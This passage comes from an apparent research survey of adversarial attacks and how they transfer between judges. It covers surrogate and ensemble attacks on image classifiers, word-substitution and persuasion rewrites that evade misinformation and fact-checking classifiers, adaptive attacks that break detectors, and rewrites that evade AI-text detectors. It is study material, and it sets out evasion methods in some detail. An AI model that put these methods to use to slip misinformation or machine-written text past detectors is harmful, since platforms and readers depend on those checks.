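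Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each one 800 inputs, trained a logistic regression to copy its outputs, and used the copy to design altered inputs. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of these inputs and Google's misclassified 89%. The results are a decade old and come from simple images, but they showed that a crude copy of a classifier can be accurate enough to build an attack that works on the original.

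### Any error, or a chosen one

With larger networks, transfer depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, using 100 photographs that all five had labelled correctly. The changes were visible, typically shifting a pixel's value by about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255.

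When any wrong answer counted as a success, attacks built on one network left the others classifying only 5–39% of images correctly. Random noise of about the same size left them at 67–86%, so most of the damage came from fitting the attack to a network, even though it was not the one being tested. Attacks built on the network GoogLeNet left another network, ResNet-152, with 39% accuracy, while attacks built on ResNet-152 left GoogLeNet with only 11%. Alignment can't explain this difference, because the angle between two networks' gradients is the same in both directions. Sensitivity might explain it, since random noise also hurt GoogLeNet the most.

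When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the surrogate gave that label every time, but the other networks gave it for only 0–4% of the images. To find out why, Liu and colleagues moved one photograph in two directions at once and mapped the label that each network gave at every point. The borders of the region with the correct label nearly coincided across networks, but beyond the border the networks gave different labels. When two networks both mislabelled an altered image in a related test, they gave it the same wrong label only 13–35% of the time. Pushing an image over a shared border is enough to cause an error, but causing a chosen error requires moving the image into a region whose location differs between networks.

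*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears when a classifier has only two possible verdicts. A lie detector, for example, can misclassify a false story only as true. Attacks on lie detectors, spam filters and malware scanners therefore all count as untargeted attacks, which transfer more easily than targeted ones.

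Liu and colleagues got chosen labels to transfer by building each attack on four networks at once and testing it on a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label for 11–46% of the images. The changes to the images were larger than before (about 30 instead of 23), but attacks of that size built on a single network succeeded at most 5% of the time, so size doesn't explain the improvement. When the goal was to cause any error, the combined attacks reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less, with smaller changes than before.

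The linear model suggests that this works because averaging the gradients keeps the part each network shares with other networks, while the parts peculiar to each partly cancel. If all the gradients have a cosine of 0.02 with one another, the average of four has a cosine of about 0.04 with a fifth, so about twice as much of the effect transfers. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks as surrogates for people for the same reason.

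Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine between the gradients of different networks ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, and concluded that the gradients were almost at right angles. If so, it is odd that so much transferred, even when the attack took only one step along the surrogate's gradient.

I think these figures are less bad for the linear model than they look, though "small cosine" has to be interpreted together with the networks' extreme sensitivity.

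A change of size 23 with a cosine of 0.02 should affect another network about as much as a matched change of size 0.5. Liu and colleagues give no figure for matched changes of that size, but they could well fool a network on many images, since matched changes of size 1.2 to 1.6 fooled their own network on every image. The model also predicts that tiny changes won't transfer, and at sizes of 1.2 to 1.6 the other networks did keep an accuracy of 84–100%.

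The gradient also changes as the image does, so its direction at the starting point may be a poor guide to an attack that takes many steps. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) gives some evidence for this from a technique that resizes the image at random while building the attack, which sometimes helps transfer and sometimes hurts it. Across eight pairs of networks, alignment at the unaltered image did not predict which images' outcomes the technique would change. Alignment averaged over the steps of the attack did predict this for all eight pairs, though the association was modest (0.22 on average).

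### Why classifiers share weaknesses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the aligned gradients of separately trained classifiers to their training data. Ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the right label very well but that people can't make sense of. A small change to the image can destroy these patterns, which the paper calls *non-robust features*. A network trained only to be accurate will use them, and so will any other network trained on similar images. An attack that alters such a pattern should therefore work on both.

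The word stem "recent", one of the word-counting program's cues, may be an example of this in text, because a liar can add it without making the story any truer. If the fine-tuned model had learned the same cue, rewrites aimed at the program would fool the model too.

According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, the main evidence is that what networks learned from adversarial examples also helped them classify ordinary images, which patterns peculiar to one training set wouldn't do. But this doesn't mean that every adversarial example works this way. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) cites a reply by Nakkiran titled "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", and it seems right that some are just bugs. On Liu and colleagues' map, one network had a small area of wrong answers inside the region where it was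 otherwise correct. The other networks had no such area, so an attack that ended up there would fool only that network.

A rival explanation is that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. The features then overlap, so changing one disturbs others. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) is a reply to Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a test on pairs of networks that started from different random settings. When all the features in the data were correlated, the networks arranged them alike and 98% of attacks transferred. When features were correlated only in pairs, 33% transferred, and with no correlations, 5% did.

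The two explanations differ on what makes a network vulnerable, but in both, structure in the training data pushes separate networks towards the same weaknesses, so an attack on one can work on another. According to the superposition result, this happens only if the data has enough structure.

The same input changes can also fool two classifiers whose internal representations differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that give identical outputs for every input but whose internal representations are rotated versions of each other. Any change to the input that fools one must fool the other. A change made directly to the internal representation transfers only to the extent that the rotation leaves the relevant directions aligned, and the fraction that transfers is again the cosine of the angle between them. For judges who read the same text, transfer therefore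 depends on how each responds to changes in the text, regardless of how it produces that response.

Two models may also share many weaknesses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the successful changes to an input span about 25 independent directions, and that two models share a significant fraction of them. It also constructs cases in which no attack transfers, so shared weaknesses are common but not inevitable.

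### Which surrogates transfer best

In *adversarial training*, developers add attacked inputs with the correct labels to the training data. The resulting networks are harder to attack, but they can make better surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on them transferred better than attacks built on ordinary networks, apparently because adversarial training makes a network rely on broader, more meaningful parts of the image, which other networks also use.

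*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, among 68 defended networks, those that best withstood white-box attacks were not consistently better surrogates. This seems to contradict the other paper, but that paper compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, whereas this one compares defended networks that differ in robustness. Adversarial training could make a network a better surrogate even if further robustness does not. The correlations also ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, which is wide enough to hide a moderate effect.

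A harder disagreement is about which networks these attacks transfer to. *Defense That Attacks* reports that they work on many kinds of network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred among adversarially trained networks, but only weakly between those and ordinary networks. Both papers found that adversarially trained networks share weaknesses, which is a problem for anyone hoping to gain safety by running several of them side by side.

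The best surrogate may also depend on the method of attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares programs that detect faked images. Attacks made with one method transferred best between detectors with the same network design, while for another method, shared pretraining (the general training that precedes the specific task) mattered more. A single measure of similarity between two judges therefore can't determine how well every attack will transfer between them.

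### Testing a defence with the wrong attack

If attacks work less well on judges they weren't fitted to, a defence can look strong simply because nobody has fitted an attack to it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) demonstrated this by testing ten methods for detecting altered images against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A *zero-knowledge* attacker fools the classifier without knowing that there is a detector. A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has no access to it, and so uses a surrogate.

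The table gives results for three of the ten. The size percentages are relative to the altered images needed to fool the same classifier without a detector.

| Detector | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for altered images (digits) | 98.5% detected | 100% of attacks succeed; changes 10% larger | 98% succeed |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers (small colour photographs) | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Attack defeats the detector; changes 34% larger | 84–98% succeed (on digits) |
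| Random switching-off of parts of the network, to see whether the verdict is stable (digits) | 75% detected | 98% succeed; changes 80% larger | 90–98% succeed |

The 98.5% in the first row measures how well the detector handles a mismatched attack. It is almost no guide to how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it. Attacks with limited knowledge succeeded nearly as often as those with perfect knowledge, but they required larger changes, more than twice as large for the first detector.

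One detector looked for unusual values in aspects of an image that normally vary very little. This worked on handwritten digits because of an accident of the data. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the edges of the pictures, which are almost always black in the originals and slightly brighter in altered ones. Photographs have no black border, and there was no detectable difference between original and altered ones.

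The detector in the last row resisted attack best. Carlini and Wagner's first fitted attack largely failed because it combined the classifier and detector into a single formula that their search handled badly. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then succeeded by using the ensemble method again, searching for changes that fooled many randomly thinned versions of the network at once. On photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly secure against an attacker with perfect knowledge.

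*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for *adaptive* attacks, which the tester builds after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test of this kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless took thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. One common mistake was to call an attack adaptive when it had been built to beat an earlier defence and never refitted to the new one.

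One of the thirteen makes a network's output jump about in response to tiny changes, so that the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction. Its developers reported an accuracy of 50.0% under attack. They had included attacks built on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest test available to an attacker without inside knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over thousands of slightly different versions of each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. They add that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such tests can't refute a claim of 50% or less. (The combined attacks in Liu and colleagues' study did far better, but on undefended networks and with changes at least twice as large.)

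Another defence adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of altered images. Existing attacks were detectable because they produced images that the classifier was either barely or excessively sure about. Tramèr and colleagues instead created altered images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise. The detector caught none of these, although it flags some unaltered images by mistake.

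In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues similarly argued that language model defences should be tested with attacks fitted to each defence.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a filter for rewritten stories, which is a detector of the same general kind. Testing it on the existing rewrites would be a zero-knowledge test, because GPT-4o's rewrites weren't made to evade a filter. A liar who knew about the filter could ask the model for a version that reads like a first draft.

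## Word changes aimed at text classifiers

In the deception experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each story once for the word-counting program, without feedback on whether the rewrite had worked. In most attacks on text classifiers, by contrast, the attacker changes a word, checks how the classifier's score moves, keeps the change if it helped, and repeats this until the classification changes. The resulting text is closely fitted to one classifier, but people may also have to read it.

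### Choosing words by asking the classifier

A typical *word-substitution attack* first ranks the words in a text by removing each one in turn and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. For the most important word, it takes possible replacements from a thesaurus or a language model and submits a version of the text with each one. A filter is supposed to discard replacements that change the meaning or the grammar too much. If no replacement changes the classification, the attack keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

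*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, labels the review negative, but labels it positive when "film" is changed to "films". No reader would judge the review differently because of one added letter, so the change is valid and the new label is wrong.

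Each version submitted to the classifier is a *query*. The attack is black-box, but the attacker usually needs the classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict.

### People against programs

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 people try to fool a classifier by editing film reviews by hand. The classifier labels reviews as positive or negative with 93.8% accuracy. Participants could only swap single words, and they had to preserve the review's meaning and grammar. After each round of swaps they saw the classifier's new confidence, and coloured highlighting showed which words most affected its prediction.

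Four automated attacks were then run on the same 170 reviews, and other participants rated the sentiment of the resulting texts. The "both" column below is the product of the two columns before it. It is approximate because the sentiment figures leave out texts that participants rated exactly neutral.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Share of these that kept their sentiment | Both | Average queries |
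|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

Comparing the participants' average of 11 queries with SememePSO's 140,956 exaggerates how efficient people are. SememePSO is wasteful, since TextFooler fooled the classifier almost as often with 515 queries. The participants' count also leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting, one for every word of the review. Including them would raise the count for a 200-word review to about 211, not far below BAE's 293. And the averages cover only attacks that fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment, which excludes most of the participants' attempts.

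People did need less trial and error to find replacements. Someone who knows English and can see which words matter needs about ten guesses, while a program works through its list of candidates. A limit on the number of attempts should therefore hinder programs more than people.

People were worse at preserving the sentiment. They fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could swap words without regard to meaning, and 49% of the time when they had to preserve the meaning. Even with that requirement, readers thought the sentiment had changed in many of the reviews that fooled the classifier. This is probably because the obvious way to get a negative review labelled as positive is to make it sound more positive, which affects readers too.

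In that sense the human attacks transferred to human judges, which counts as a failure here. Unlike the truth of a story, the sentiment of a review is more or less whatever readers take it to be, so if readers change their verdict, the classifier's label should change too.

Changing a word can fool a classifier without changing the sentiment people read in the text. One review described a film as among "the dullest movies i ve ever seen". A participant changed "dullest" to "simplest", TextFooler changed it to "neatest", and BAE changed it to "liest", which isn't a word. All three versions fooled the classifier, but readers still rated them as clearly negative.

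### What readers make of the altered text

Whether readers notice that someone has tampered with the text also matters, because a garbled review may get past a filter but convince nobody.

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) checked the output of TextFooler, their attack, by having two native speakers judge 100 sentences per task. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack more thoroughly. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both short of "agree". The changes increased the number of errors found by a grammar checker in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

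In one successful attack, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but the new label was arguably correct for the altered text.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's filter stricter. Replacements had to be much closer in meaning to the original word, the whole text had to stay nearly the same by an automatic measure, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. Readers now agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived, but the attack's success rate on three collections of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. A more exhaustive search under the same rules raised the rate only from 10.6% to 12.0% on one collection. Dropping just the rule about similar words brought it back to 53–87%, so most of the attack's success had depended on words that weren't really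 synonyms.

An attacker who wants a bad review labelled as good only has to preserve its sentiment, not everything it says. TextFooler preserved the sentiment 93% of the time in the comparison with people, so it doesn't follow that only 5–14% of the original attacks were valid. The stricter standard makes more sense when the content matters to the attacker, as in a false news story.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger test with 378 participants, nine word-based attacks and more than 3,000 texts from three collections of reviews. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts in random order. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. The paper's introduction presents the other 28.1% of altered texts as understood differently because of the attack. But participants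 also got 11.2% of the originals wrong, so the attacks probably account for only about 17 percentage points.

The differences between attacks were large. Participants chose the correct sentiment 55.4% of the time for BAE, barely better than guessing, and 85.9% of the time for TextFooler, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the original texts. BAE had looked much better in the comparison with people, where 82% of its successful attacks kept their sentiment. That study averaged several ratings per text, dropped the neutral ones, and used only long reviews, where one odd word matters less than in a single sentence.

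In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), participants labelled 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals as computer-altered. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy would be about 69%. Morris and colleagues had found almost the same accuracy, 69.2%, when people sorted TextFooler's sentences from real ones, and 58.8% for the stricter version of TextFooler. Participants in both studies knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. Somebody reading restaurant reviews isn't looking for signs of this and would presumably notice less.

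Tonni and colleagues studied a different property, *adversarial closeness*. They showed people an original text beside a version altered by TextFooler, with the changes highlighted, and asked how different the two were, from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). The average rating was 2.82 for 1,800 pairs of customer reviews and 2.94 for 603 pairs of film reviews. Only 10% of the customer reviews and 17% of the film reviews were rated 1.

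They suspected that three kinds of change affected the ratings. TextFooler sometimes alters names, as when "china", the country, becomes "porcelain". It also uses word forms that don't fit the sentence, or brings in foreign words, so that "my next full years bill" becomes "my next holistic aged lois" (*lois* is French for "laws"). Only altered names had a statistically significant effect, with an average rating of 3.12. Together, the three kinds explain less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so most of what bothers readers must be something else.

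The paper then adds rules against all three and applies them to the 449 customer reviews with the worst ratings. New ratings were better for 247 of them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the original ratings came from one person each and raters disagreed a lot. Three people gave the same rating to only 7% of the texts they all saw. Many texts that a single rater disliked would therefore get a better rating from someone else without any change. The overall average also improved, from 2.82 to 2.54, but it had to, because the calculation uses the new version of a text only where that version got the better rating. The comparison also covers only closeness, not how often the stricter attack still fools the classifier, which fell for the stricter version of TextFooler.

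### Practising on one classifier

An attacker who targets the same classifier repeatedly can learn which changes work on it. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) built XARELLO, a program that does this by reinforcement learning. It tries changes and gets a reward when they move the classifier's score in the direction the attacker wants. It attacked misinformation detectors for four tasks, including checking claims against evidence and recognising news articles from highly partisan sources.

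The same team's *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes TREPAT, an attack that requires no practice beforehand. A language model rephrases a passage, and TREPAT splits the rephrasing into separate changes, such as "surge in" for "rise of". It tests these on the classifier and combines the most promising. A simpler version submits the whole rephrasing. Both are limited to 50 queries per text, because social media sites probably allow an account between 10 and 100 posts a day.

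The two papers share a set of test texts, so their results can be compared. The table gives success rates against BERT-based classifiers, with the average number of queries in brackets. BERT-Attack is a generic word-substitution attack.

| Attack | Claims with evidence | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 77% (147) | 97% (648) |
| XARELLO without practice | 86% (74) | 56% (600) |
| XARELLO after practice | 99.5% (7) | 58% (564) |
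| BERT-Attack, at most 50 queries | 31% (47) | 0% (50) |
| TREPAT, at most 50 queries | 44% (34) | 19% (44) |
| TREPAT, whole rephrasings, at most 50 queries | 64% (25) | 30% (38) |

The most useful comparison here is between XARELLO with and without practice, because only the practice differs. On short claims, practice cut the number of queries to a tenth. It made almost no difference on news articles, probably because they are so long that the five changes allowed during practice rarely flipped the verdict and so rarely earned the full reward.

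The figure of seven queries excludes those XARELLO made during practice. It went through 3,200 claims 20 times, with five attempts at each claim and up to five changes per attempt, for a total of between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. An organisation that has posted misinformation for years might gain some of this experience, but nobody could send that many test posts to a live platform unnoticed.

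Generic attacks such as BERT-Attack depend heavily on feedback from the classifier. BERT-Attack fooled the classifier on 97% of the news articles with hundreds of queries, but on none with 50. It uses one query per word to find out which words matter, so on a long article it runs out of queries before changing anything. TREPAT's rephrasings are better first guesses, but it also uses the classifier's score to choose among them. Przybyła and colleagues point out that a real platform would normally show only whether it had accepted a post.

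Newer classifiers were not clearly harder to attack. XARELLO scored higher against Gemma, an open language model from Google, than against BERT on the papers' measure, which combines attack success with similarity to the original text. TREPAT's results also showed no sign that the larger models were reliably more robust.

The obvious next step in studying target alignment would be to let XARELLO practise on one classifier and attack another. Przybyła and colleagues say that adversarial examples "are not transferable" and would work only on the classifier they came from. But they say this in a discussion of ethics, and their experiments always pair XARELLO with the classifier it practised on. Attacks on images often transfer, so the claim needs a test. It may be right about changes as specific as XARELLO's, which would make them a good example of a close fit to one classifier that is useless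 against others, but the results so far can't establish that.

XARELLO's changes seem specific to BERT, which splits words into pieces that XARELLO learned to swap. It changed "vocations" to "vassations" and "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically". Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 altered texts and thought readers might miss some of the changes, since people recognise words largely by their first and last letters. Other changes made the sentence ungrammatical.

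Two linguists compared 350 of TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing attack, without knowing which attack had produced which text. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's text as closer to the original meaning in 64–75% of cases, depending on the task. They were more divided about which text sounded natural, and for claims with evidence they preferred the competitor's. The comparison included only texts with which both attacks had fooled the classifier, so the linguists' verdicts apply only to successful attacks.

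### Persuasion techniques against automated fact-checkers

Propagandists have developed many techniques for persuading people, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism and deliberate vagueness. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested such techniques on automated fact-checkers. The researchers used a small language model to rewrite claims with 23 techniques. Annotators checked a sample of 690 rewritten claims against the evidence, and the researchers dropped eight techniques that too often changed the correct verdict or left it unclear.

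The main target was a classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It labelled claims about facts in Wikipedia as true or false, sometimes from the claim alone and sometimes with the relevant evidence. With evidence, its accuracy on short claims fell from 94% to 76% when the attacker picked a technique at random, and to 85% with ordinary synonym swaps. When the attacker could try all 15 remaining techniques on each claim and keep the most damaging, accuracy fell to 16%.

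Accuracy combines two kinds of error, and the results differ between them. This may therefore not be a counterexample to target alignment, even though techniques meant for people worked on a machine. The table shows how often the classifier mislabelled rewritten claims whose originals it had judged correctly, first for the short claims and then for a collection of longer ones.

| Condition | False claims labelled true | True claims labelled false |
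|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, random technique | 31%, 32% | 22%, 30% |
| With evidence, random technique | 7%, 4% | 39%, 45% |
| With evidence, most damaging technique | 76%, 43% | 100%, 100% |

When evidence was attached, the classifier accepted few of the persuasively reworded false claims and rejected about two in five of the true ones. If the rewording had made claims more believable to the classifier, the classifier would have accepted more of both. Instead, the rewording mostly made claims harder to match with their evidence, and the classifier could answer only "true" or "false", with no option for "unsure".

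Most single techniques also rarely fooled the classifier when it had evidence. Slogans got 74% of the short false claims past it without evidence, but only 7% with evidence. With evidence, loaded language, changing the subject and attacks on someone's reputation each succeeded 4% of the time or less. Vagueness was the exception, at 38%. It replaced "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months" and "Thanksgiving" with "holiday season", which left less for the evidence to contradict. Vagueness also did the most damage to the search for evidence that precedes classification. It cut the share of relevant evidence found in the first five results by 54 percentage points for a search engine that matches words and by 44 points for one that compares meanings.

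People are probably vulnerable to vagueness too. Leite and colleagues cite a study by Glockner and others in which human fact-checkers disagreed about vague claims. A person or a program checking a claim against a source needs specific details, so an attack that removes them should affect both. This is consistent with human and machine judges relying on some of the same cues. So is the finding that the same randomly chosen rewrites lowered the accuracy of three different classifiers by almost the same amount, between 13 and 14 points on average.

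The 76% differs because the attacker fitted that attack to the classifier by trying every technique and keeping the best. If each of the 15 rewrites had an independent chance of success equal to its technique's average, at least one would succeed for about 74% of the short false claims and 57% of the longer ones. The actual figures were 76% and 43%. An attacker can make a strong matched attack from many weak attempts by using the classifier's score to pick the one that works, even if none of them was designed for that classifier.

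The result therefore doesn't count against target alignment. Without selection, the techniques rarely had the effect on an evidence-based classifier that they are meant to have on people, and the one that worked best seems to exploit something that both classifiers and people depend on. The comparison is incomplete because the experiments measured the classifiers' verdicts but not whether people, the intended target, believed the rewritten claims. Slogans written by a 7-billion-parameter model, such as "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!", may not be very persuasive.

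## Machine-written text before readers and detectors

Some judges have to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The right answer depends on where the text came from, so it stays "machine" however a model rewords its own output. Nearly every rewrite is therefore a valid modification, which wasn't true of the altered reviews. The exception is text that people and models wrote together. *Overview of the ‘Voight-Kampff’ Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff et al., 2025) reports a contest in which 21 detectors had to sort such texts. The best had an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

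In 2019, the machine-written text that people found hardest to recognise was the easiest for software to detect. The difference came from the way a language model picks its words, not from any attempt to deceive.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "She poured the tea into a", for example, a model might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 20%, "pot" 8% and "glass" 5%. Tens of thousands of other tokens, most of them absurd here, share the remaining 7%.

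*Unrestricted sampling* draws from the whole list, so it occasionally picks an unlikely word such as "giraffe". *Top-k sampling* keeps only the k likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities so they add up to 100%. With k = 2, it picks "cup" 75% of the time and "mug" the other 25%. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the likeliest tokens up to a fixed total probability. With a total of 93%, it keeps all four containers. The number of tokens it keeps varies from word to word, because a few may reach the total when the continuation is obvious, while an open-ended sentence may need thousands.

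Absurd tokens are rare at any one step, but the risk of sampling at least one grows with the length of the passage. If the least likely tokens have a combined probability of 4% at each step, a passage of 192 tokens will contain about eight of them on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.96¹⁹², or about 1 in 2,500.

### Students and a detector in 2019

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested how well people and software could detect text from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released that year. They generated the text with top-k sampling (k = 40), nucleus sampling (p = 0.96) and unrestricted sampling. For each method, they fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on about 200,000 machine-written passages and the same number from web pages. The human raters were university students who had first gone through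 ten examples as a group. Crowdsourced workers without this introduction did no better than guessing.

The table gives accuracy on 192-token passages, where chance is 50%. The last column is for a classifier that only counts words.

| Sampling method | Students | Fine-tuned BERT | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64% | 88% | 79% |
| Nucleus | 77% | 81% | 60% |
| Unrestricted | 71% | 79% | 59% |

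Dropping unlikely words removes many of the errors that people notice, such as contradictions and sudden changes of subject. One recognizably machine-written passage called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital". Dropping these words also makes the model overuse common ones, which a program can detect but hardly any reader would notice in a paragraph. In a count of opening words, the 500 most common tokens made up 80% of those in top-k text, compared with at least 1,100 tokens for the same share in human writing and text from the other methods. This also explains why counting words worked so much better for detecting top-k text.

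If people's results were the exact reverse of BERT's, people would have found unrestricted text the easiest, but they did slightly better on nucleus text. Ippolito and colleagues treat those two as equally hard for people, which seems right, since each score depends on 50 machine-written passages and fewer than 90 judgements of them. The 22 students also varied widely in accuracy, from 58% to 85% among the ten who judged at least 25 passages. Even BERT's order is uncertain, because its AUC was lower for nucleus text (0.89) than for unrestricted text (0.92). The difference between top-k and the other two methods is much more certain, at least for BERT, whose AUC on top-k was 0.99.

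Ippolito and colleagues conclude that people and detectors rely on different qualities of a text. The paper's agreement figures fit this but add little support, because the students shared few mistakes with one another as well as with the detectors. Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of passages, which is the rate expected if each is right 71% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated (0.71² + 0.29² = 59%). On the same assumption, a student and a detector that is right 80% of the time should agree on 63%, and the actual figures were 61–70%.

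### Detectors that had trained on something else

The researchers also gave each detector text from the other sampling methods. (The scores on matching text differ slightly from those above.)

| Detector trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90% | 57% | 44% |
| Nucleus | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Unrestricted | 48% | 64% | 82% |
| All three | 89% | 74% | 72% |

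The detector trained on top-k text was 44% accurate on unrestricted text, which is worse than guessing. It labeled human writing "machine" more often than it did GPT-2's. It had presumably learned to treat a shortage of rare words as a sign of machine writing, but unrestricted sampling produces many rare words.

Top-k text was easier for BERT to detect, at 88% accuracy, only after BERT had trained on examples of it. Someone who switched from unrestricted sampling to top-k would have fooled a detector trained on the old output, whose accuracy fell from 82% to 48%, and would probably have fooled more people too.

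Detectors trained on nucleus-sampled text did best on text from the other sampling methods, probably because nucleus sampling falls between them. Training on a mixture of methods also helped, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on nucleus-sampled text and on text sampled without restriction.

### Readers who use language models

People can learn from examples as well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to judge non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles. The four freelancers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles but also about 52% of the human ones. They were more or less guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

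These four took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine, and correct grammar as a sign of a person. Text that a model writes to appear human may fit these beliefs. In *Trying to be human* (2024), Kleinberg and others had people and a language model write relationship advice or plain descriptions, with or without an instruction to seem as human as possible. Other people then judged whether a person or the model had written each text. The instruction made only the model's texts more convincing. With it, the model wrote in a more conversational and informal style, referred to itself more and used simpler words.

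The other five freelancers often used language models to write or edit. Russell and colleagues recruited four of them after the first of the five had scored almost perfectly, so they are not a random sample of users. All five judged 300 articles in five batches, and their majority verdict was wrong on one article. The table shows the percentage of machine-written articles that each judge caught, out of 30 per column. GPT-4o and o1-pro are OpenAI models from 2024. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors. The last two detectors in the table are openly available programs that measure how predictable the words are to a language model.

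| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, "humanised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Average expert | 93 | 95 | 79 | 74 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 100 | 77 | 47 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 57 | 87 | 23 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 60 | 73 | 7 |

For the last column, the researchers bought lists of clues from the five experts, compiled them into a guidebook, and asked o1-pro to write articles that would evade a detector following it. An attack could hardly be fitted more closely to human readers. Yet it didn't change the majority verdict, and it made programs it wasn't aimed at much worse at detection, which is the opposite of what target alignment predicts.

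The five experts' majority vote caught every humanised article, which hid how much worse two of them had done individually. One had caught only 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and caught none of the humanised ones, having come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. An editor relying on that expert alone would have missed them all. Another caught 90% but wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles, up from 7%. Because the first expert missed every humanised article, at least three of the other four had to be right each time. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would have caught about 97%, so the perfect score took only a little luck.

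The attack could also address only the clues that the experts had described, and it introduced new ones, such as giving people titles like "Dr." much more often than journalists do. A judge limited to the guidebook did far worse. Following it and reasoning step by step, GPT-4o caught 87% of the plain o1-pro articles but 3% of the humanised ones. The match with the guidebook can't fully explain this drop, because GPT-4o's detection rate also fell without the guidebook, from 57% to 7%. Avoiding stock phrases probably makes a text less predictable, which would also hurt programs that measure predictability.

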